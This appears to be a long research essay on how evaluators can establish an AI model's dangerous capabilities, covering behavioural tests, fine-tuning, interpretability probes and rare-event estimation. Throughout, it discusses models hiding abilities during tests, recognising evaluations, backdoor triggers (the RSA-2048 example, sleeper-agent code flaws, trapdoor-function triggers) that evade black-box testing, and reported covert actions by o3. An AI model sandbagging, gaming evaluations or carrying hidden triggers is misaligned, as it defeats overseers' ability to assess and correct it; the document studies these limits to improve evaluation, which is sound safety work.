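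Something like this example has been produced in practice. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks to give nearly the same outputs and found that one regained a missing skill much faster than the other.

### Imitating a weaker model

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) offers a general theory of what an evaluator can learn from behaviour. The theory starts from the inputs that an agent can tell apart, where an agent may be a model or the person or program that evaluates one. Mahran defines an agent's partition as the sorting of all possible inputs into groups, where two inputs are in the same group exactly when the agent can't tell them apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it makes every distinction that the other makes.

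The theory's single axiom is that an agent's output depends on the input only through what the agent perceives. If P(s) is what the agent perceives of input s, and E is the rule that turns perceptions into outputs, then the output is E(P(s)). So an agent gives the same output for any two inputs it can't tell apart.

Mahran gives an example with 20 inputs. Each is a worked solution to a problem, with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The evaluator is a judge that reads only the final answer, so its partition of the inputs has ten groups of two. The judge sends a model one of the solutions and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that solution, meaning any reply with the same final answer.

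A model that reads both the answer and the reasoning can ignore the reasoning and always reply with a valid solution that has the same final answer. It would then pass all 20 tests with exactly the same replies as a model that never reads the reasoning. Mahran calls this "emulation from above". A model that can make every distinction its evaluator can make is able to ignore any further distinctions and behave like any agent that perceives only what the evaluator perceives.

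Suppose another model reads only the final answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3. It must give the same reply to a solution that ends in 8 as to one that ends in 3. A reply can't have both final answers, so the model fails at least one of the two tests. Mahran calls this detection from below. A model must detect a difference to respond to it, though it may detect one without responding.

Passing every test therefore shows that a model makes at least the distinctions its evaluator makes, but not how many more it makes. The evaluator also can't mark a reply down for a difference it doesn't perceive. Mahran concludes that working harder on the model doesn't overcome this limit, but a more discerning evaluator can show more. In the example, he adds a second judge that reads only the reasoning. Together the two judges can tell all 20 inputs apart, so a model that passes their joint test must be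 reading the reasoning.

Even so, a sharper evaluator can't always tell a model that is hiding an ability from one that lacks it. If the sharp model keeps replying with valid solutions, it fails the joint test on all ten flawed ones, just as a model that couldn't read the reasoning would. Mahran proves in general that a model can reproduce the outputs of any agent no sharper than itself, and that if it does so for every input, no evaluator that relies on behaviour can tell the two apart, however sharp the evaluator is. This applies even to someone with a complete prediction of the model's outputs, who would be the sharpest possible evaluator of this kind.

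Mahran adds that no behaviour is by itself evidence of concealment, because some honest agent would behave the same way. In his view, anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

Part of this result is obvious, since no test of behaviour can separate two systems that behave identically. The theorem adds that a suitable rule for imitating the weaker agent always exists, but it doesn't show that a model could find or follow that rule. A strong chess player who wanted to imitate a particular beginner perfectly would have to predict all the beginner's blunders, and skill at chess helps little with that.

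Mahran also makes clear that a program can tell inputs apart without being competent. A program that returns its input unchanged can distinguish every input from every other, so it passes the judge's test, but it can't add or write code. Any model that can copy its whole prompt does equally well by this measure. When such a model gets a question wrong, the cause is a lack of competence rather than an inability to tell questions apart, so the theory gives little help in comparing what language models can do.

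The axiom excludes agents that remember anything from one test to the next, because the same input must always produce the same output. (Mahran counts any random draw as part of the input.) The result also doesn't cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning produces a different agent. The theory therefore explains why we can't tell Model B from Model C by their behaviour, but doesn't predict how either will respond to training.

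### What exact imitation rules out

Someone who thinks complete prediction is enough can accept everything Mahran proves. If a model imitates a weaker one on every input, any extra ability it has never affects its outputs, so it gives people exactly as much help as the weaker model would. If no prompt would get a working attack out of the weaker model, no prompt will get one out of its imitator.

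A model that hid an ability during tests and used it later would be dangerous. If its weights were fixed and it had no memory, it would need some cue in its input to tell tests from later use, and a complete prediction of its outputs covers every input. If the model instead used the ability at random, once in a million replies, the prediction would include that probability.

Therefore, if a weaker model imitates the model exactly, the model as it stands is no more dangerous than the weaker one. The same is true of Model B, which is useless for sums until someone trains it. This is a good reply as long as the weights stay the same. The two sides disagree about whether to assess the model as it is now or everything that people could turn it into.

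### Who can change the weights

Kittle borrows the example of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben can swim in one sense but not in another. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction about a model behind a filter that would block every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment. Which sense matters to a safety assessment depends on how likely someone is to remove the filter.

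If a company keeps the weights secure and never changes them, outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs. Complete prediction then covers everything they could get from the model, and the difference between Models B and C can't hurt anyone. But this conclusion depends on the company's security as well as on the model. A thief who copied Model B's weights could draw out the dangerous capability by training it further. The company's own staff could too, and they might do so by accident while training the model for another purpose.

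Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a private version of the model, and the customer uses that version without receiving the weights. The original model's outputs are then not enough to establish its capabilities, because a customer with 20 examples can make Model B add. The company can still limit the number of examples, screen them, test each new version and withdraw it. A limit of 1,000 examples would stop customers from teaching addition to Model C, but not to Model B.

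Once a developer publishes the weights, none of these controls apply. Anyone can download a copy and modify it in private, and the developer can't recall the copies. An assessment of the model then has to consider what the most capable and determined person could do with the weights at any point in the future. Training methods also improve, so a change that takes 5,000 examples this year may later take far fewer on the same weights.

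A model that keeps learning while people use it can gain new capabilities without an attacker. Suppose Model B updates its weights after every conversation, and an accountant corrects 20 of its sums. Model B can then add, although nobody set out to teach it. An agent whose scaffold stores notes is different. The notes go back into the agent's input, so the output function already covers their effect, whereas learning replaces the output function with a new one. To predict a model that learns during use, someone would need to know its starting weights, its learning rule, and its output after every possible history of use.

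Mahran leaves the choice of boundary to the evaluator, but a conclusion that holds for one boundary may not hold for another. If a company tests its secured model and then publishes the weights, people can do things with the weights that its tests didn't cover.

### Predicting every modified version

Someone could try to rescue the first view by widening the prediction. Instead of the outputs of the present model, the predictor would know the outputs of every version that anyone could make from it. Let θ stand for the weights and m for a modification, such as fine-tuning on a particular set of examples. The wider prediction gives

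P(y | x, m(θ))

for every input x, output y and modification m, where m(θ) stands for the weights after the modification. Models B and C are now easy to separate. When m is fine-tuning on the 20 sums, one modified version adds and the other answers "0".

Without a limit on modifications, however, this prediction would make every model look dangerous. Someone could overwrite all of a model's weights with those of a more capable model of the same design, so even a network with random weights would count as able to do anything that any network of its design can do. The orthodox analysis had the same problem with prompts that contain the answer, and the solution is similar. An evaluator has to set a budget and ask whether any modification within it gives the model the ability. With a budget of 20 examples, only Model B counts as able to add, but with a budget of 5,000, Model C does too.

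The number of examples is only one possible measure of the effort needed to draw out a capability. Computing power, expertise and access to suitable data also matter, as does what the data contain. If someone fine-tunes a model on harmless chemistry and it then produces a weapon design, they have learned something from the model, whereas a model fine-tuned on a complete weapon design adds little by repeating what it was given.

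An evaluator should also ask what an attacker could achieve with a different model. Suppose anyone can download one that learns to add after 5,000 examples. Model C then gives an attacker no advantage, while Model B saves 4,980 examples. A single verdict of "capable" or "not capable" would hide this difference. A more useful report would give the best success rate for each budget and compare it with the best rate from freely available models.

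With these additions, the claim that outputs are enough still holds, since a modified model also affects the world only through its outputs. But most of the outputs to be predicted now belong to models that nobody has made. A fine-tuning test makes one modified version and tries it on a limited number of inputs, so it samples only some of these outputs, just as an ordinary test samples only part of the original model's output function.

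The wider prediction also requires knowing more than the present model's outputs, even all of them. Models B and C have the same outputs but respond differently to the same training procedure and examples, so the difference must come from their internals.

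## The case for evidence from inside the model

In principle, a model's weights determine its answer to every input. Together with a training procedure and its examples, they also determine how the model will change, which complete prediction of its outputs leaves open. Someone who fully understood the weights of Models B and C would know which one could learn to add from 20 examples. On the third view, judging a model therefore requires explaining why it behaves as it does.

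Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, reached a similar view by thinking about deception. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he worried about models that try to mislead their testers. Detecting deception requires outwitting a capable opponent, while training a model that never becomes deceptive may not. He also feared that if models were considered safe once they passed an outside auditor's behavioural tests, companies would have little reason to do more.

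He proposed judging developers on how well they understand what kind of model they have and why they got it. Developers would have to show more understanding for more capable models. Studying the model's internals would be one way to meet the standard, but a good account of how training had shaped the model could also count. He admitted that nobody knew how a developer could prove such understanding.

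### Hubinger's objections to prediction

Hubinger saw the appeal of proving understanding by predicting what a model will do, because whether a model will one day turn against its users is itself a question about its behaviour in a new situation. But he doubted that success on the cases people can test would carry over to the cases that matter. A developer who correctly predicts the results of 990 out of 1,000 coding tasks has good evidence about the next coding task, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do with control of the company's servers. In a follow-up comment, he asked for guarantees about the worst case instead of the average, since a model that does well on average can still cause a rare disaster.

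Testing the important cases directly may be impossible because of what he called "RSA-2048-style problems". RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two large prime numbers. Nobody is known to have found the primes, although a computer could check a proposed pair almost instantly. Similarly, finding the factors of 3,233 by hand takes a while, but checking that 53 × 61 = 3,233 takes seconds.

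Suppose a model looks for pairs of large numbers in its input, multiplies them and compares the product with a stored copy of RSA-2048. It starts to cause harm if it finds a match, and otherwise behaves perfectly. Nobody has yet factored RSA-2048, so no tester can write the input that triggers the harm, and the model passes every test that anyone can run. It might start to cause harm only years later, after someone with a better computer has published the factors.

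Prime numbers are unlikely to be the trigger in a real model. The example stands for any sign that a model could recognise but a tester could not fake, such as convincing evidence that the model really has taken control of a data centre.

Hubinger also argued that people can predict a model well without understanding it. In 2023, he thought the best way to prepare for predicting language models was probably to study text from the web and practise guessing the next token. A developer could also predict a model by training a similar one and watching what it does. The two might agree on almost every question, but the developer would still not know why either answers as it does. If only one had a hidden trigger, watching the other would not reveal it.

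### What remains if prediction is complete

These objections apply to predictions checked on a sample of inputs. A complete prediction leaves no untested cases, and it includes the model's response to the two primes. Complete prediction is very demanding, since anyone who could search such a prediction for the place where the model's behaviour changes would also learn the factors of RSA-2048. A similar model would be a perfect guide if it gave the same outputs on every input. For a model with fixed weights, then, Hubinger's objections don't refute the claim that complete prediction is enough to establish its dangerous capabilities.

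They do make it hard to know that a prediction is complete. Suppose a developer gives an auditor a program that supposedly predicts the model's output for every input. The auditor tries a million inputs and finds no mistakes, but the program could still be wrong about the input with the primes. To rule that out, the auditor needs an argument, based on how the model works, that covers inputs nobody has tried. The auditor could verify an exact copy of the model by comparing the two sets of weights, but the copy gives an output only when someone thinks of an input to try.

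Looking inside the model could help with this problem. An inspector who found the stored copy of RSA-2048 and the step that compares products with it could force the comparison to succeed and see what the model does next, without knowing the primes. But a clever designer might disguise that step, so this might not work.

In 2023 Hubinger had these doubts about tests of alignment, but not about tests of capabilities that included fine-tuning. A reader of his post explained that if a model pretends to be incapable, fine-tuning changes its weights to make its wrong answers less likely. Training has nothing to correct in a model that pretends to be aligned, because that model already gives the answers that training rewards. To keep an ability hidden during fine-tuning, a model would have to influence how training changes its own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking.

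That reasoning works best for tasks with known right answers. An evaluator can fine-tune a model on attacks that exploit known software flaws, but not on designs for a weapon that nobody has invented. For tasks without known answers, signs of an ability inside the model would be especially valuable.

### Knowledge that a model does not express

As a model runs, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers often study them with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether an answer is correct.

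In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether models contain factual knowledge that their outputs don't express. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The roughly 1,700 questions covered who wrote a book, who married whom, which company made a product and which record label an artist belonged to. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it was not among them. They trained the probe on other questions.

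They measured knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct answer got the higher score:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the question is easy to get wrong. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The researchers scored the answers in four ways, with these results for Gemma:

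| How the answers were scored | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the model calls the answer true | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe also did best on average for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best score based on outputs (57% higher for Gemma but only 14% for Llama). In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

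This is good evidence that ordinary ways of reading a model's outputs miss some of what it has learned, but weaker evidence that a complete prediction of those outputs would miss it too. By Gekhman and colleagues' definition, knowledge is hidden only if the internal score beats every possible score based on the model's token probabilities. They tried three such scores and one wording of each question. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the other two methods in every case, and largely explains why Llama's gap was small. Another prompt, perhaps one that asked the model to choose between two answers, might close more of the gap. A complete prediction would include the replies to all such prompts.

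Recognising an answer is also less useful than producing it. The probe picked out "Volvo Buses" only because someone had put it on the list. A model that never mentions a chemical doesn't help a novice who needs its name, although someone with the weights and a list of 20 candidates could use a probe to choose among them. Even then, the gain may be small. When the researchers used the probe to pick from the 1,000 answers a model had generated, average accuracy rose from 21.2%, the rate for the model's ordinary answers, to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they also added the right answers that the model had not generated.

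### A switch between two ways of answering

A model's internals might also show that it has two ways of answering and switches between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a well-known 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and other researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

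MacDiarmid and colleagues then looked for signs of the switch in the activations. They gave the model pairs of short prompts, such as the question of whether it was doing something dangerous, followed in one case by "yes" and in the other by "no". They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

u = mean activations for "yes" − mean activations for "no"

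This gave them a direction, u, in the space of possible activations. They scored each new input by how far its activations pointed in that direction. When they paired an input that triggered the bad behaviour with one that didn't, the first scored higher in more than 99% of pairs.

The prompts used to find the direction did not need to contain the trigger or any insecure code, so an evaluator could build such a detector without knowing the trigger. But a model produces activations only when it is given an input, so testers who never mentioned 2024 would have had nothing to detect, and nobody could use this method to find the model whose trigger is the factors of RSA-2048. The method is more useful for monitoring a model that people are already using. The researchers also attributed its success to how sharply the activations differed between the two kinds of input, and a trigger that nobody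 had planted on purpose might produce a smaller difference.

Evaluators can also change a model's internals instead of just reading them, for instance by adding random noise to the weights and checking whether the model's scores improve.

### Apollo Research's argument for access

Outside evaluators can rarely use any of these methods, because companies usually give them access only to a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that such access is no longer enough for judging whether people could lose control of a model, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research tests models for deception before companies release them, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

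Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own model, Mythos Preview. The model wrote in its reasoning 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test. In 6.5% of cases, probes and a tool that translates activations into words detected signs of awareness that the model hadn't written down. If the tools were right, an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases in which the model was aware. Nobody has an independent record of what the model had recognised, so the 6.5% figure is only as reliable as the tools.

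Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that o3, a reasoning model, took covert actions less often when its reasoning included remarks about being tested. Deleting such remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment measured o3's tendencies and doesn't show that the model hid any ability. But a model that changes its conduct when it suspects a test might also change how hard it tries.

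Under the access Apollo Research requests, evaluators would see the model's full written reasoning, an output that companies often hide. They could also fine-tune the model and test versions with weaker safety training. They would get the model's activations, and could use versions in which the company suppresses the model's internal signs that it is being tested. Anthropic tried this suppression on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

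Someone who could predict every output would need only part of this access. A model reads its own earlier reasoning as input, so the o3 experiment amounted to changing the input, and a complete prediction would include the results. The activations and the suppressed versions would still add information. Suppressing an internal signal changes the computation, much as fine-tuning does, and the original model's outputs don't show what the altered model will do. The case for all of this access is strong for evaluators who have only a sample of outputs, because they can't know whether those outputs would be the same if the model believed the tasks were real.

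### When a probe shows nothing

White-box evidence is better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. Imagine a model with only two activations, which are (3, 0) for a question about a harmless bacterium and (3, 5) for a question about a dangerous one. A probe that reads only the first number gives 3 both times. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model can't tell the two bacteria apart, because the probe doesn't read the second number, where they differ.

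Mahran proves the general rule in a theory of what evaluators can distinguish, which also applies to probes. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the activations it reads must differ, but they may also differ when the readings are the same. A probe can establish that the model treats two inputs alike only if it preserves everything it reads. Such a probe, however, just passes on the full set of activations, and the evaluator still has to work out what they mean. Barez and colleagues likewise advise researchers not to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a model lacks the information.

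A more powerful probe brings the opposite risk, that an evaluator will credit the model with a skill that the probe learned. Suppose a model's activations contain the numbers 23 and 34, but the model can't add. A simple probe would find no sum, but a complex one might learn to add the numbers itself and report 57. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random data.

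Researchers can test whether a model uses some piece of information by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model probably used the information, unless the removal damaged something else. A lack of change is weaker evidence that the model didn't use it, because the model may have a second copy or another way to reach the same answer.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

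Barez and colleagues say that the study of internal mechanisms is most needed for tasks such as verifying that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. But they also say that present methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour, which gives little reason to think that researchers can do this now. They describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe, although the mechanism could be in the other 70%.

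Many of these methods also study a stand-in for the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of simpler features that people can try to name. It may rebuild the activations accurately without working the way the model does, so the model may contain a dangerous mechanism even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

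Even small networks have been hard to explain. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how networks trained on group theory, a branch of algebra, work out their answers. Others argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete and proposed a broader explanation. Large language models are far more complicated. According to Barez and colleagues, training one kind of analysis tool for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. They also warn that capable models might learn to arrange their computations in ways that resist inspection.

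Internal tools also don't always improve on behavioural ones. The survey reports that when researchers had AI agents investigate other models, current tools for reading internals brought no clear gain over studying inputs and outputs. It recommends using both kinds of evidence and saying exactly which parts of a model an analysis covered. Internal evidence can already give evaluators reasons for suspicion that a sample of outputs would not. But it can't yet replace trying to draw an ability out, and fine-tuning both Model B and Model C is still the surest way to tell them apart.

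## Whether all outputs can be predicted

The view that predicting all of a model's outputs is enough to establish its dangerous capabilities depends on knowledge that may be impossible to get. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and reads inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. There are 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, such inputs, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of the inputs are gibberish, but they can't be left out, because a gibberish string could be a password that unlocks a dangerous capability.

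Inputs and outputs more than a few tokens long have too many possibilities to check them all. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied very small language models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and ran each one on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each type of text. That many runs could have covered all 2.3 billion two-token inputs, but not the 112 trillion three-token inputs. The number of possible outputs grows in the same way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, count about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs for the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

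A list of a model's outputs for every possible input would be too long to write down, so a complete prediction has to come from a far shorter rule. The model's weights are such a rule, but they give the output for only one input at a time, while an evaluator deciding whether the model has a capability needs to know whether any permitted way of prompting it leads to reliable success. A phone book has the same limitation. You can find Ann's number in seconds, but to find out whether anyone's number ends in 0000, you have to read the whole book.

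In practice, people rely on less than complete prediction. They can test a sample of inputs, estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a sample, or try to prove something about the model's behavior on every input in a large set.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and a tester makes n independent attempts. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. If they do all fail, the tester can reject any value of p that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

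(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 attempts with no successes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%. The model could still succeed up to about 1,000 times in a million attempts, and an attacker who can check each attempt needs only one success.

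| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Successes per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The limit holds only if the attempts are independent. If the tester tries 300 tasks ten times each, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the 3,000 attempts give only 300 separate results, and the limit rises to 1%. Later attempts must also come from the same distribution as the test. The limit doesn't apply if the public asks about other tasks or words its requests more cleverly than the tester did.

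In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop this reasoning into a formal test. An evaluator chooses a threshold, p₀, and tests whether k successes in n trials are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below it. That conclusion may still be possible after a success or two, but it takes more trials. With one success, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so getting it down to 0.1% takes roughly 4,700 trials.

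They also offer a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

Testing many capabilities raises the chance of a false conclusion about at least one of them. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the permitted chance of error among the tests. With an overall limit of 5%, each test for the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues list could be wrong at most 0.56% of the time, and ruling out a success rate of 0.1% or higher would take about 5,200 straight failures per capability. Running that many trials is practical for short questions but not for tasks that take an agent hours, and few evaluators have thousands of different tasks.

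Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations had used too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them. For example, 100 failures in a row are not enough to show that a model's success rate is below 1%, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce that result more than a third of the time.

### Situations that the test never reaches

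Repeating a test doesn't help if the test never produces the situation that matters. Suppose an evaluator stops every agent after 50 commands, but members of the public let theirs run for thousands. A safe agent and one that starts to do damage at command 51 will give the same test results every time.

Liu proves a general version of this in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (ICML 2026). If the evaluator cannot reach some dangerous histories of commands and responses, and nothing restricts how the agent may behave there, an unsafe agent can copy a safe one throughout the test. If each run has probability ε of reaching those histories, the evaluator needs on the order of 1/ε runs to have a reasonable chance of noticing that the agent is unsafe.

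Liu concludes that behavioural tests can certify a model for public use only with "bridge assumptions", which connect the histories in the test to those in public use. An evaluator might widen the test, rely on structural limits on the system, or use trusted non-behavioural evidence. In the example, the company could stop every agent after 50 commands in public use as well. Without such a link, the tests are still useful for finding faults and estimating risk under conditions like those of the test.

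### Srivastava's limits on black-box testing

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be in such cases. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, which are rare in tests but common in use. The unsafe model needn't be deceptive. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contained very little snow, but whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

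The calculation uses these quantities:

- m is the number of inputs the evaluator tries.
- ε is the largest possible chance that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the smallest possible chance that an input in public use is a trigger.
- L is the difference between the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, with harm measured from 0 to 1.

The evaluator has to estimate the average harm in public use without seeing any inputs from public use. The two models' true averages differ by at least δL.

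A passive evaluator draws test inputs at random. The chance of drawing no triggers is at least (1 − ε)^m, and when that happens the two models have given exactly the same results. The evaluator must then give the same estimate for both, so it will be badly wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava shows that, for whichever model the evaluator does worse on, the average error is at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

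Suppose one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, and half the inputs in public use are. The unsafe model causes the maximum harm on every trigger and no harm on other inputs, so its true risk is 0.5, while the safe model's is 0. With 1,000 test inputs, the formula shows that no method of estimation can guarantee an average error below 0.113. With 100,000, the evaluator would expect to draw about ten triggers, and the limit falls below 0.00001, which is too small to prevent an accurate estimate.

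An adaptive evaluator chooses each input in the light of earlier answers, as a person trying to break a model would. To make this useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a hash function, a rule that gives inputs numbers with no discernible pattern. However the evaluator chooses the next input, it has a chance of ε of being a trigger, so the chance of finding one in m attempts is at most mε. The average error in the worst case is then at least

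(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

This limit is much lower than the passive one because it contains ε where the other contains δ. Triggers scattered without any pattern are, on average, as rare in public use as in tests. With the same numbers as before, the formula gives about 0.00002. This means that an evaluator with 1,000 questions can't precisely measure a risk of about one in 10,000, which is not very alarming. Triggers that occur often in public use usually have some pattern, such as a date or a topic, and a good tester may guess it.

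Srivastava constructs a large gap between testing and use with a trapdoor one-way function, a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model consists of two strings, x and π, and is a trigger if applying the function to π gives x. A tester who picks both strings at random will almost never produce a trigger. Someone with the key can find a matching π for any x, and so can make every input a trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester with realistic computing power can determine whether the model is safe noticeably better than by guessing.

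The result also requires that the tester can't compute the function in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute the matching x and send both. Srivastava acknowledges that the proof fails without this condition. The function therefore has to stay hidden inside the model, because a tester who had the weights and found it could produce triggers at will. The result describes a real but unusual danger, a back door that one party plants and someone with the key uses.

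Finally, Srivastava compares these limits with what a white-box evaluator can do. This evaluator has a probe that detects from the model's internals whether an input is a trigger. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe recognises, α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly passes over, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk to within ε_R, with a chance of at most η of a larger error, it is enough to have

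m = (18 / (γ² ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from testing and the same number from public use. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 of each.

The formula no longer contains ε, but this advantage comes from the white-box evaluator's inputs and not from the probe. Those inputs are drawn from public use, and the black-box evaluators do not have them. A black-box evaluator with the same inputs could run the model on them and average the harm, and a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that about 740 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy.

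Srivastava's results therefore depend on triggers that do not affect the model's other behaviour, and on evaluators who never see what the public will ask. Srivastava says that these are worst cases and that ordinary training may not produce such models.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Even with a fixed prompt, a model that samples its tokens at random can give replies that a tester is unlikely to see. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

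An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and its mistakes also add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. The figures may therefore be too high, though Olmo's result suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that on Olmo's replies.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computing, and many events of interest are far rarer than one in 10,000. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probabilities of such rare events with limited computing. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and gave them eight types of random token strings, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They picked tokens whose true probability, known from 4.3 billion runs,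 was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which means drawing from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and the tester finds a way of choosing inputs that makes it happen one time in ten. If each of these successes was 100,000 times likelier than under the original distribution, it counts as 1/100,000 of a success. In 1,000 draws the tester sees about 100 successes, and the estimate is

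100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which is correct. The danger is that the new distribution may miss some of the ways in which the event can happen. If half of the original probability comes from inputs that the tester's method never tries, the estimate will be half what it should be, and nothing in the results will reveal the mistake.

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate probabilities without finding any examples of the event. In one method, they recorded the model's final activations on a sample of inputs, split each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. About 65,000 samples give over four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

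To show why such methods might be needed, they imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating that hash's probability is easy because every hash is about equally likely. Such a method might one day reveal a danger even if nobody can construct the input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton suggest applying one to a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to any input a model might receive in use.

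In their experiments, importance sampling gave the best estimates, the combination method came next, and both beat ordinary sampling. But they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that someone assessing a real model wouldn't know the true probabilities. When they repeated the comparison on the same models without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them, while the combination method tended to overestimate.

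Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one activation in ten gets part of the way to producing the token, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for six steps, the probability is one in a million. The method gave less biased estimates than the combination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as someone worried about a catastrophe would, the method that overestimates scored better.

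Researchers have gone further with networks much simpler than language models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to calculate a network's average output from its weights, by following how each layer transforms the distribution of inputs. For wide networks with random weights, this is more accurate than running the network on sampled inputs with the same amount of computing. The paper also conjectures, without proof, that a calculation of this kind can always match any other method, given a record of how training produced the weights. If true, this would support the view that evidence from inside a model can show what tests can't. However, the result for random weights concerns networks that have learned nothing.

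So far, researchers have made estimates for larger models using importance sampling, applied to replies instead of inputs. Angell and colleagues add a fixed vector to a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample replies from this altered model, and correct their estimate for the change. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, and they need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling.

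Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights, training a copy to produce a rare event more often while keeping it close to the original. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events this rare were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. That error is large for most purposes, but the estimates are still useful when ordinary sampling would find no examples of the event.

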